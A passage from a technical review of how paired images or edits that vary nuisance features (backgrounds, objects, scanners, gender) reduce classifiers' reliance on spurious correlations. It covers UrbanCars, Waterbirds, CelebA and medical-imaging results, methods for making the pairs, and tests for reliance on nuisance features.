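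Other ways of preparing fixed features do not need pairs. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests whitening, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. This reduces a linear classifier's bias towards the simplest features. Worst-group accuracy generally improved, but it stayed about the same on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The paper's explanation is that the simple features need not be the spurious ones. Whitening uses no information about which features should not matter, which is what pairs directly provide.

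A more flexible classifier on the projected features would not solve the brightness problem, because the projection has already removed the information. Bai and colleagues regard nonlinear classifiers as a straightforward extension, but describe learning a nonlinear form of the unstable subspace as a deeper challenge. Such a method would have to learn from the pairs which variation it can remove without losing information about the class. With few pairs, a flexible enough map could fit the noise as easily as the nuisance change.

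## What the pairs have to vary

Consistency penalties and projection act only on differences that occur within pairs. If no pair changes a nuisance feature, the classifier can still use it. *Coverage* is the extent to which the pairs represent the nuisance variation that can occur when the classifier is used.

Bai and colleagues tested an extreme case on CueMNIST, their dataset of digits with two colour cues. Projection with 256 pairs scored 75.9% when the pairs changed both cues, but 0.02% when they changed only one. In the second case, the classifier could still use the digit, but it relied on the cue that the pairs had not changed almost every time.

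Removing one nuisance feature can also make a classifier rely more on another. The three-variable model shows this if Y has two effects, B for the background and O for an object beside it. Let X₁ cause Y, let B and O each equal Y plus noise, and give every noise term variance 1. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then finds these weights:

| Nuisance features removed | Weight on X₁ | Weight on B | Weight on O | Mean squared error |
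|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B and O | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

X₁, the background B and the object O carry overlapping evidence about Y. When the classifier can no longer use B, it splits B's weight equally between X₁ and O. A developer who makes only pairs that vary the background therefore gets a classifier that is more sensitive to the object than before.

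### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. Each picture shows a car in the centre and another object on the right, against a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The backgrounds and objects are also either urban, such as alleys and fireplugs, or country, such as forest roads and cows.

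In training, the background and the object each match the class 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car, background and object.

The next table shows results for networks trained with ERM or GroupDRO. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data. The other columns give the drop from that average, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both do not match the car.

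| Training | Average accuracy | Drop, background | Drop, object | Drop, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO with both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for one nuisance feature, GroupDRO reduced reliance on that feature and more than doubled the drop for the other.

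Methods that guess the nuisance feature had the same problem. One, EIIL, uses a partly trained network to divide the training data into artificial environments. After one pass through the data, an ERM network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When EIIL used a network trained for one pass, the drops were 4.2 points for the background and 24.7 for the object. With a network trained for two passes, the drops were 21.5 and 6.8 points.

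Li and colleagues proposed training a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, plus a classifier that recognises the kind of shift and uses it to weight the layers' predictions. The method reduced the drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The developer must know both nuisance features beforehand but doesn't have to label them in every picture.

Later results show that the trade-off is avoidable. In the UrbanCars comparison in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), ShortcutProbe had drops of about 3 points in all three cases. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 20.0% for ERM and 80.5% for GroupDRO with group labels.

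### Background pairs, object pairs and both

Bai and colleagues used UrbanCars to test whether two types of pair complement each other. A background pair keeps the car and object but replaces the background with one of the opposite category. An object pair replaces only the object. Every collection had 256 pairs, and the classifiers were linear models on CLIP features, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

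| Background pairs | Object pairs | GRIT, background mismatched | GRIT, object mismatched | GRIT, worst group | Consistency penalty, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% | 52.9% |
| 128 | 128 | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| 114 | 142 | 78.2% | 85.2% | 71.7% | 67.9% |
| 54 | 202 | 73.7% | 87.5% | 67.9% | 63.3% |
| 0 | 256 | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% | 42.6% |

ERM's worst-group accuracy was 20.4%, so even one type of pair helped. Combining the two types raised GRIT's worst-group accuracy by 15 points over background pairs alone and 28 over object pairs alone. Results for the consistency penalty followed the same pattern. With a much larger collection of 2,048 pairs of each type, projection reached 77.4%.

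The gain from mixing depended on how the program chose its settings. For the table, it used worst-group accuracy on validation pictures from all eight groups. When it instead used average accuracy, with each group weighted by its training frequency, GRIT's worst-group accuracy was 51.7% with an even split and 49.3% with background pairs alone. A developer who can't measure performance on mismatched pictures may therefore see little benefit from better coverage.

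Under the frequency-weighted rule, each type of pair also lowered the score on the other type of mismatch. ERM with GRIT's optimiser settings scored 69.4% when the background was mismatched and 81.5% when the object was. Background pairs raised the first score to 87.3% but lowered the second to 69.0%, while object pairs lowered the first to 53.9% and raised the second to 93.8%.

The best split between background pairs and object pairs is hard to predict. Changing the background moved the CLIP features much further (a mean squared distance of 61.0) than changing the object did (16.2). If each factor occupied a single direction, perpendicular to the other, the weaker signal would be strongest when both factors contributed the same total squared distance. That requires about 54 background pairs and 202 object pairs, but this split did 4 points worse than an even one, probably because the factors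 are not single directions. Object changes were spread over even more feature directions than background changes, and the leading directions of the two overlapped strongly.

### Edits that change the label

Researchers working on text had already found that the variety of edits can matter more than their number. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Nitish Joshi and He He studied edits that change the label. For example, changing "eating" to "drinking" can make a sentence contradict a description it used to match.

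In a linear model adapted from Rosenfeld and colleagues, each feature equals the label times a mean, plus noise of variance 1. An ideal edit moves all the causal features to the other class's mean, reverses the label, and leaves the nuisance features alone. Each nuisance value then appears once with each label, so the nuisance features no longer correlate with the label, even though nobody specified which features were nuisances.

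The same cancellation affects any causal feature that the editor leaves alone. Let m be the share of the causal signal that the edits change, with the causal and nuisance signals equally strong. In a test where the nuisance features are random, the mean squared difference from the ideal predictor's output is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

for a model trained with the edits, and 1/6 for one trained without them. The edits are harmful if m is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a threshold of 0.767, but their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited causal features. At m = 0.6, for example, the error with edits is 0.125, which is already lower than 1/6.

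They then trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each training set had 1,400 examples, either all ordinary or half of them edited in one way. Training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy on edits that swap single words from 75.2% to 67.8%, and on edits that change a negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Most of these drops in accuracy disappeared when the training set had 7,000 examples, only a tenth of them edited.

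Joshi and He found that accuracy on a different dataset rose when they added more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Collecting more edited examples helped less, and beyond about 2,000, ordinary data did better, probably because people kept making the same kinds of change. The edits also strengthened an existing spurious correlation between negation words and contradiction. Accuracy on examples with a negation word but no contradiction fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

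The need for variety carries over to invariant pairs, and so does the risk that editing introduces new correlations. The danger to unedited causal features does not carry over, because the label stays the same:

| Type of edit | Features that the edit changes | Features that the edit leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the label | The classifier learns to use them | They lose their link with the label, even if they are causal |
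| Keeps the label | The classifier learns to ignore them | They keep their link with the label, even if they are nuisance features |

If a developer replaces the sedan in an UrbanCars picture with a truck and changes the label, the edit weakens the class's links to both the background and the object, even if the developer thought of neither. Replacing the alley in the background with a forest road and keeping the label does not weaken the link between class and object, because the fireplug is still there. However, the sedan and truck pictures are not an invariant pair, because their labels differ.

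### Making copies or reweighting the data

If the training set already contains some exceptions, a developer could give them more weight instead of making new examples. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches when a label y, such as a patient's condition, is correlated with a known attribute c, such as which caregiver wrote the note.

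Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), so that rare combinations count for more. Counterfactual augmentation instead estimates how every caregiver would have written each note, and averages the loss over all versions. With unlimited data and perfect copies, both approaches remove the correlation. With N examples, the bounds on the risk, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ, are:

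- reweighting: weighted training risk + √(2d·log(1/δ)/N) + d′·log(1/δ)/N
- augmentation: training risk on all versions + √(log(1/δ)/N) + error from imperfect copies

Here d is the average squared weight and d′ is the largest weight. The paper prints the ratio inverted, which would give a finite d even when some combinations never occur and reweighting is impossible. With two equally common labels and two equally common caregivers, d is about 5 if label and caregiver match 95% of the time, and about 25 if they match 99% of the time. Reweighting needs roughly d times as much data to keep its main error term the same size.

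For example, only 20 of the 8,000 pictures in the UrbanCars training set have both a background and an object that don't match the car. Making all eight groups count equally means giving each of these pictures a weight of 100, so a quarter of the loss depends on them.

The error from imperfect copies does not shrink as N grows, so augmentation can do worse than reweighting if the copies are bad enough. In a simulation with eight attribute values, Feder and colleagues made copies that moved only part of the way to the new value. When the correlation was strong, augmentation still did better than reweighting, even if the copies moved only about a fifth of the way on average.

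For real clinical notes, they worked with vectors that represent the text:

1. Take a patient's progress note from earlier in the hospital stay.
2. Find a patient with similar medication and laboratory results, and the same first caregiver, whose discharge summary a different caregiver wrote.
3. Compute how the second patient's vector changed between the progress note and the discharge summary.
4. Add this change to the first patient's progress note, which gives an estimate of the summary that the other caregiver would have written.

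This assumes that similar patients' notes would change in the same way under the same caregiver. When finding medical conditions in notes from other hospitals, a classifier trained with these estimates had precision more than 7 percentage points higher and recall more than 8 points higher than one trained in the ordinary way. Reweighting, IRMv1 and GroupDRO also helped, but less.

Asking a language model for additional notes, without controlling the caregiver, gave the smallest improvement at the other hospitals. In a similar test on restaurant reviews, where mentions of food were correlated with the rating, adding generated reviews without controlling whether they mentioned food lowered accuracy from 64% to 62%. Reweighting raised accuracy to 68%, and rewriting reviews to change whether they mentioned food raised it to 75%. The extra reviews helped only when they varied the attribute correlated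 with the rating.

### Choosing the factors and dividing the pairs

A developer has to start by listing whatever could differ between the training pictures and the pictures in use, such as background, nearby objects, lighting, camera and compression. The factors most strongly correlated with the class should probably come first. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) took the images with a nuisance property, varied the share of them that belonged to one class, and reversed the correlation in the test. On altered handwritten digits, methods for reducing shortcuts gave no substantial gain when this share was 85% or less. At 95%, most of them improved the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the classes, by roughly 5 to 10 points. The study did not test invariant pairs, but they too have little to correct when the correlation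 is weak.

A factor can correlate with the label without the classifier using it. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a check for text classifiers that takes little work and also makes sense for images. The check looks at training examples where a cue is present but the label contradicts it, and counts how often the classifier still predicts the label associated with the cue. If this happens no more often than when the cue is absent, making counterfactuals for that cue is a low priority. The check is impossible on a set like Waterbird-100, which has no contradicting examples.

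Looking at the classifier's mistakes can suggest further factors to vary, but it isn't enough to establish what caused them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a group of misclassified images may result from one cue, several cues, or a lack of useful evidence in the image.

Every factor on the list needs some pairs, since the model can still make full use of a factor that has none. An even split is a reasonable start, given the UrbanCars results, which the developer can then adjust using validation pictures in which each factor disagrees with the class. Within a factor, the changes should differ from one another. Bai and colleagues note that repeating a change in one direction cannot reveal the other directions, however many pairs there are. A hundred pairs that move a bird from the same lake to the same forest may do little to stop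 the model from relying on desert backgrounds. A factor that barely changes the features also needs more pairs or larger changes, because noise can hide it.

None of this protects against a factor that nobody listed. Li and colleagues found one in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the websites of carton factories. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Versions of CLIP, trained on at least hundreds of millions of web images, became 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate on cartons with the watermark, so the larger training sets had not removed the shortcut.

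Pairs that vary the background would not have covered the watermark, and may have made it more useful to the network. Training with altered backgrounds or textures raised a network's accuracy gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, but the validation set has only 50 carton pictures, so the difference is three pictures. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) calls it impractical to require knowledge of the exact shift when there may be many spurious correlations. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not require this knowledge, but it needs training environments in which the link between watermark and class varies.

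## How paired images are made, and what goes wrong

Once a developer has chosen which features the pairs should vary, someone still has to make the pairs. The method depends on how much the developer knows about the nuisance feature. There are roughly four levels of knowledge:

1. The developer can write a rule that changes the feature exactly, such as one that turns red digits green.
2. The developer can't write such a rule but can mark which pixels belong to the object, and can then paste the object onto another background.
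3. The developer can't point to the feature in the pixels but can name it, or knows which images have it. A generative model, meaning a network that produces images, can then make the change.
4. The developer doesn't know what the feature is. The pairs then have to be existing images that show the same object, or appear to.

Making pairs by rule gives the most control over what else differs between the two images, and matching images that merely look alike gives the least. Bai and colleagues' theory assumes the pairs already exist. They regard making pairs, and checking that the pairs keep the information the task needs, as work specific to each application.

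### Rules that change one feature

Applying a rule is the easiest way to make pairs, and usually gives the cleanest ones. Bai and colleagues made their Coloured MNIST pairs simply by rendering each digit in both colours. They split the digits into training, validation and test sets before colouring them, so no digit from a pair could reappear in the test set.

A hand-written rule changes only what its author thought of. The chest X-rays in PadChest, a Spanish collection, come from two scanners, and some images from one scanner, but none from the other, have text printed into the picture. A rule that varies brightness and contrast would leave the text in place. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, argue more generally that simple hand-written transformations cannot reproduce the effects of different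 hardware, calibration and processing software.

A rule can also alter an image too much. If a program compresses a photograph so heavily that thin spectacle frames disappear, the two versions are no longer a good pair for a classifier that detects glasses.

### Cutting and pasting

To place an object on a new background, a program needs a mask r, which is 1 for pixels that belong to the object and 0 elsewhere. If x is the original image and b the new background, the program computes for every pixel

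new image = r · x + (1 − r) · b.

Bai and colleagues made their background pairs for UrbanCars by pasting the same car and object onto an urban background and a country background.

Making the masks takes the most work. Chang and colleagues used about 45,000 annotated training images in their ImageNet-9 experiments. They suggest using pretrained segmentation models, which mark objects automatically, or drawing a few masks by hand for each new class and using a program to extend them to the rest. Automatic masking still needs some supervision. For UrbanCars, the usual segmentation settings failed on 16 car pictures. Fourteen needed a lower confidence threshold, and two needed a different program.

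Making pairs requires far fewer masks than editing the whole training set. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2026), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on Waterbird-100 with 124 pasted pairs, compared with 37.9% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They used a revised version of their method, IPG, that compares the two images within each pair instead of averages over many pairs. The earlier version reached 68.6% with 300 pairs.

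The most obvious faults are errors at the edge of the mask. A mask that is too tight cuts off a beak or a leg. If it is too loose, a waterbird photographed on a lake keeps a thin rim of water wherever the program pastes it. Both images in the pair have this rim, so the network can still use it to predict the class.

A hole in the shape of an object also shows what was there, so Chang and colleagues cut out rectangles when they removed objects from ImageNet-9 pictures. The table shows how the way they filled the holes affected their results on two other datasets. It also includes edits that kept the object and changed the background. The researchers used all the edited images as additional training examples, not as pairs.

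| Edited images added to training | Waterbirds, mismatched background (accuracy) | Camera traps, new locations (area under the ROC curve) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 70.2% |
| Background replaced with noise | 80.7% | 70.9% |
| Background pixels shuffled | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Background from another class | not tested | 70.8% |
| Object replaced with grey | 81.9% | 69.7% |
| Object replaced with noise | 73.2% | 70.8% |
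| Object's pixels shuffled | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| Object covered with copies of the background | 81.6% | 70.4% |
| Object replaced by a generative model | 85.6% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, two of the crude fillings did more harm than good, and the most natural one did best. Covering the object with copies of the background helped there but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9, from 71.0% to 58.8% when the test backgrounds came from other pictures of the same class. Chang and colleagues recommend trying several fillings on each dataset.

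On the camera-trap pictures, none of the edits in the table changed the score by more than 1.3 points, about the spread between runs. The Waterbirds test pictures are themselves composites, so training on composites prepares a network well for them, whereas at a new camera location the light and the camera differ as well as the background. The generative model had also never trained on camera-trap pictures, which may have made its fillings less natural. The best result, 74.0%, came from covering the object with background and also penalising the network for being sensitive to pixels outside the animal's box.

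Pasting can also produce unrealistic scenes, such as a duck standing among trees without a shadow. Such a pair still meets the definition of an invariant pair, provided that the classifier should recognise the duck anyway. However, the network's features may change partly because the picture looks pasted, in which case the pair provides less information about the difference between two real backgrounds.

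File formats can cause a similar problem. In the Waterbirds pairs of Bai and colleagues, one member is an original JPEG file and the other is a new composite saved as a PNG file, a format that adds no compression traces. This difference does little harm within a pair, because the network learns to ignore the format along with the background. But all 240 training examples of the rare combinations were also new composites, while the other 4,555 training images were originals. A classifier could in principle learn that a picture without fresh compression traces shows a bird that doesn't match its background. Saving both members of a pair with the same program, as in the UrbanCars pairs, avoids this.

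### Learning the change from scanner labels

A scanner affects the whole image, so no mask can separate its influence from the patient's body. Roschewitz and colleagues trained a generative model on images labelled with the scanner that took them. Its encoder turns an image x and its scanner label s into a code z, and its decoder turns a code and a label back into an image μ(z, s). To simulate another scanner s′, the program takes three steps:

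1. Encode the original image, and keep the residual x − μ(z, s), the part that the decoder fails to reproduce.
2. Replace the label s with s′.
3. Decode the same code with the new label, and add the residual back.

In general the model rescales the residual in the last step, but here its scale was fixed, so the result simplifies to

x′ = x + μ(z, s′) − μ(z, s).

The new image is the original plus the difference between two decoded images. This helps preserve small details, such as a tiny calcification in a mammogram, because whatever the decoder misses carries over from the original. Any fine trace of the old scanner that the decoder misses also carries over.

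The method needs a scanner label for every image and enough images from each scanner, but no diagnoses. The mammography model was trained on 223,086 images from a US collection that covered five scanners. About 90% of the collection came from one scanner, so the program drew images from the others more often during training. A single graphics card generated more than a million small mammograms in under seven hours. Training the image encoder afterwards took much more computing power.

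Roschewitz and colleagues tested the edits with a classifier trained on real images to recognise scanners. It assigned the edited image to the intended scanner 94% of the time for chest X-rays but only 77% for mammograms. In the remaining cases, the paired images may show too little of the intended difference between scanners.

Weak edits can be remedied by training the generative model further until such a classifier detects the intended change in its images. Earlier work found that this can exaggerate properties that were meant to stay the same, an error called *attribute amplification*. Softer training targets reduce this error. Roschewitz and colleagues considered their images good enough without the extra training.

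A correlation between scanner and illness could cause a more serious error. If a hospital uses one machine mainly for very sick patients, a model that receives only the scanner label may learn that images from this machine show more disease. It may then add or remove signs of disease when it changes the label, and a network trained on the resulting pairs would learn to ignore those signs. The method is easy to apply because it needs only the scanner label, but the label gives the model no explicit way to tell differences caused by the machine from differences between its patients and others.

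Roschewitz and colleagues used the pairs for *contrastive learning*, which trains a network without class labels. The program makes the features of the two images in a pair similar and pushes them away from the features of other images in the batch. For features zᵢ and zⱼ of a pair, the loss in the SimCLR version is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every image in the batch except i. A network that gives every image the same features satisfies a consistency penalty perfectly. With N pairs in the batch, its loss here is log(2N − 1), no better than picking the partner at random.

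They compared three ways of training by testing how well a simple classifier could identify the scanner from the resulting mammogram features. Its balanced accuracy was 85% after training on real images only, 87% after training on real and edited images as separate examples, and 68% after training on the same images as pairs. The edited images therefore reduced the scanner information only when they were paired with the real ones.

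Pairing also helped in diagnosis, with larger gains when fewer labels were available. With 3,249 labelled chest X-rays and fixed features, it raised the area under the ROC curve for pneumonia by 2.5 points on one PadChest scanner and 0.6 on the other, compared with training on real images only. On mammograms from Vietnam, which were not used to make the pairs, pairing improved breast density prediction by 4 to 6 points with 560 to 1,121 labelled images. Treating the edited images as separate examples gave smaller and less consistent gains.

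### Editing by written instruction

Some recent generative models can edit a photograph according to a written request, so the developer only has to describe the change. Surner and colleagues used one of them, FLUX.1 Kontext, to make pairs for the CelebA task, where hair colour is the class and gender is the nuisance feature. They proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 1,300 training photographs from each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. This used nearly all of the 1,387 blond men.
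2. Ask the model to change the person's gender and keep the hair colour, age and position, and produce three versions of each photograph.
3. Discard pairs in which the hair colour changed, the gender did not change, or something else changed markedly, such as accessories, skin tone or the position of the head.
4. Train the network with up to 1,208 of the pairs.

Three versions of 5,200 photographs make 15,600 edited images, many more than the training used.

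The requests had to be worded differently for different groups. For a dark-haired man, the request was to keep the hair colour. For a blond woman, it specified a man "with clearly blond hair", because the model might otherwise have changed the hair along with the gender. But if the woman's hair is only slightly blond, the man's may be much blonder, and the pair then differs in the causal feature.

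Surner and colleagues call the underlying problem entanglement. Gender and hairstyle are correlated in real photographs, so a realistic change in one often changes the other. Every pair also contains one real and one generated image, so the two images differ in whatever traces the generative model leaves.

They ran IPG with different numbers of pairs on three datasets, each with a different source of pairs. The scores are test accuracy for Coloured MNIST and worst-group accuracy for the others:

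| Number of pairs | Coloured MNIST, colours swapped by rule | Waterbird-100, birds pasted | CelebA, edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 16.1% | 37.9% | 47.8% |
| 40 | 67.6% | 83.9% | 67.5% |
| 124 | 71.2% | 86.3% | 66.8% |
| 388 | 72.1% | 86.9% | 73.2% |
| 1,208 | 72.8% | 87.0% | 74.7% |

(The researchers tuned the settings for Coloured MNIST on images with reversed colours, so the IPG scores in that column are oracle results.)

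On CelebA, 1,208 pairs raised worst-group accuracy by almost 27 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 90.8%. The result was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points over ten runs, compared with 0.5 for the same number of pairs on each of the other datasets.

Just Train Twice (JTT), a simpler method, did better than IPG on the worst group. It trains one network, finds the training images it misclassifies, and trains a second network with more weight on those images. JTT needs no pairs, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1%, although its average accuracy of 88.0% was lower than IPG's. GroupDRO, which needs a gender label for every training photograph, reached 88.9% in the worst group.

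JTT works here because CelebA contains real photographs of blond men, and a network that relies on gender tends to misclassify them. Waterbird-100 has no such exceptions, so JTT has nothing to emphasise. Edited pairs are therefore most useful when the training set has no examples of the rare combinations. If it includes even a thousand real ones, a developer should probably try giving them more weight first.

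### Photographing the same object twice

Making pairs by rules, pasting or editing requires someone to identify the nuisance feature, or at least to mark the object. With two real images of the same object, the developer needs only a record that they show the same object. For example, if a laboratory images one specimen under two microscopes, the pair captures every difference the microscopes make to the image, including differences nobody has noticed.

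Bai and colleagues give a simple model in which this works. Suppose that a network's features have the form

z = A·c + B·v,

where c is the content that determines the label, v is everything that depends on the measurement, and the columns of A and B are perpendicular. Two images of one specimen share c, so their difference is B·(v − v′). The content cancels, even though nobody has said what v is. With enough pairs that vary v in different ways, the differences cover all the nuisance directions. But if every pair compares the same two microscopes, the pairs may show little of what a third would do.

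The difficulty of making paired images depends on the object. A laboratory can scan a glass slide as often as it likes, but a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. A developer would therefore normally have to look for patients who already have X-rays from two machines, and the disease may have changed between the examinations. Even in images taken minutes apart, the patient can stand or breathe differently.

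Roschewitz and colleagues list several other natural pairs in medical archives that researchers have used for contrastive learning, including neighbouring slices of a CT scan, neighbouring patches of a tissue sample, and different views from one mammography examination. These pairs are plentiful, but both images normally come from the same machine, so a network can't learn from them to ignore differences between machines. A tumour may also appear in one slice and not in the next.

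Real pairs also tend to differ in more than the feature of interest. In Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's glasses experiment, where JPEG quality was the nuisance feature, pairing different photographs of the same person helped less than pairing each photograph with a recompressed copy. But a developer would need to suspect compression already to think of making those copies.

### Matching images of different objects

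If no object appears twice, a developer can pair different objects that look alike. Surner and colleagues measured how much worse this works than exact pairing on Coloured MNIST, where exact pairs are available. In one test, they randomly paired training images of the same digit, for example any two sevens. In another, they used a network trained on grey images to choose the most similar pairs of the same digit.

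| Pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two images of the same digit, chosen at random | 62.6% |
| The most similar images of the same digit | 67.2% |
| The same image in both colours | 72.8% |

Even random matches did far better than ERM, which scored 16.1%. But these matches used more information than the training labels contain, since the labels show only whether a digit is low or high. Random matches within those two classes would have paired fives with nines.

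The closest matches depended on a network that had no access to colour. No equivalent network is available for most photographs. To match birds regardless of background, a developer needs a network that already ignores backgrounds, which is what the pairs are supposed to produce. An ordinary network may match a duck on one lake with a duck on another, so the background hardly varies within the pair. To get around this problem, MatchDG alternates between improving the features and improving the matches, but most of its matches on rotated digits were still not true pairs.

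Matching errors can also be systematic. Suppose most of the waterbirds photographed on land are geese and most of those on water are ducks. Matching across backgrounds then usually pairs a goose on land with a duck on water, so the two images differ in species as well as background. Adding more pairs reduces the effect of random errors but not of this one.

Researchers have used patients' records to match similar medical images, but this has the same weakness, because two women of the same age can have different diseases. When Bai and colleagues tried random and nearest-neighbour matches on Waterbirds, their projection method failed.

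### Checking the pairs

A developer should first check that the edit made the intended change. When the edit is to the scanner or background, a classifier trained to recognise that feature can check this automatically, as in the scanner test that 94% of the edited chest X-rays passed. This check doesn't show whether anything else changed.

To check that an edit has preserved the causal feature, the developer needs a measure of that feature that does not depend on the nuisance feature. An ordinary classifier for the task is a poor choice. A hair-colour classifier trained with ERM relies partly on gender, so its answer may change even on a pair that differs only in gender. Discarding every pair on which its answer changes would remove the most useful pairs and leave those the classifier already handles correctly. Comparing the average colour of the hair before and after the edit would be safer.

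Averaging such measurements over many pairs can show whether an error is tied to the nuisance feature. Suppose that an editing model makes the hair blonder by 0.2 in every photograph that it edits. Write each pair as (difference in hair, difference in gender), always subtracting the man from the woman:

- Turning men into women gives (0.2, 1).
- Turning women into men gives (−0.2, 1).

With equal numbers of both kinds of edit, the main direction of the differences is gender alone, so projection removes only gender. If the model instead makes women blonder and men darker, both kinds of edit give (0.2, 1), and adding more pairs does not correct the error. The developer can tell the two cases apart by averaging the change in hair colour separately for each direction of editing.

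Editing in both directions and in every class also helps when the edited images double as labelled training examples. If the only edited images in the training set showed blond men, any trace left by the editing model would predict blond hair.

People can judge some changes better than any program. A reviewer who sees the two images side by side can quickly notice a missing earring or a turned head. At five seconds per pair, reviewing 124 pairs takes about ten minutes, while 15,600 candidates would take almost 22 hours. Reviewers will miss differences that are hard to see, such as compression, but a developer can look for these by training a classifier to tell edited images from originals. If the classifier succeeds easily, the edits leave traces, and the developer should make sure that the traces are equally common in every class.

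Discarding doubtful pairs usually lowers accuracy only slightly. On Waterbird-100, accuracy with 40 pairs was only about three points lower than with 1,208. The CelebA results improved more with additional pairs, but they varied so much between runs that the trend is uncertain. But discarding pairs can bias the collection if the edits fail more often for some kinds of picture, such as faces in profile or people with dark skin. The developer should therefore count the remaining pairs in each group and replace the missing ones.

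The last check is for source images shared between the training and test sets. Composites reuse parts of other pictures, so the same background or object can end up in both sets and make the results look better than they are. Bai and colleagues searched their UrbanCars images for such overlaps and found six pairs of identical files under different names in different sets, which affected at most six of the 2,000 validation and test images. They also found 908 photographs that had supplied different objects to different sets. They kept these overlaps so their dataset would match the original construction.

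## Testing whether a classifier still uses the nuisance feature

Even when the pairs are good, a classifier trained on them may still use the nuisance feature. The usual check is to measure its accuracy in a new environment. High accuracy there does not rule out use of the nuisance feature, which may accompany the same class in both environments. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model could do well at any hospital whose archive consists mainly of treated patients and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated ones.

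Worst-group accuracy isolates the cases where the nuisance feature and the class disagree, but it needs enough of these cases to be reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that with only two validation images from a rare group, a long search over settings may select a model that classifies both correctly by luck. A model that guesses between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 20 such models almost certainly will. On one version of CelebA, the setting chosen by validation accuracy was not the best on the test data.

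### Agreement on held-out pairs

A more direct test uses image pairs held out from training. The tester runs the classifier on both images in each pair and counts how often the predictions match. This measures sensitivity to the edited factor, but a classifier that predicts the same label for every image also gets a perfect score.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Half the birds are waterbirds, and each bird appears once on water and once on land. In the ordinary test images, 95% of backgrounds match the bird.

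| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, pairs | Pairs with the same answer | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "waterbird" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Uses only the background | 95% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses only the bird, right for 90% of birds | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises 80% of birds, uses the background for the rest | 99% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

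The last two classifiers are equally accurate on the pairs, and only the agreement column shows that one of them uses the background. The first and third classifiers each give the same prediction for both images in every pair, so accuracy is needed to see that the first is useless. On ordinary test images, the classifier that uses only the bird is less accurate than both classifiers that use the background.

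With two classes, if the classifier gives different answers for the two images in a pair, exactly one is right. The last column therefore equals accuracy on the pairs minus half the share of pairs with different answers.

Counting the pairs on which the classifier's answer changes misses changes in confidence. If a classifier always gives "waterbird" a probability of 99% on water and 51% on land, its answer never changes within a pair, so the tester should compare probabilities too. The number of pairs also limits the conclusion. If the answer changes on none of 300 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). As with training pairs, the result covers only the factor that differs within the pairs.

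### Heat maps

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction, can also serve as a test. If a map highlights the lake behind a bird, the classifier may be relying on the background. But a map shows only where the influential pixels are, so it cannot separate a digit's colour from its shape. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) shows a similar failure on faces, where the maps highlight the area around the nose and do not separate concepts that overlap there. A map that highlights the bird is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the bird's shape.

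### Letting the classifier determine the edit

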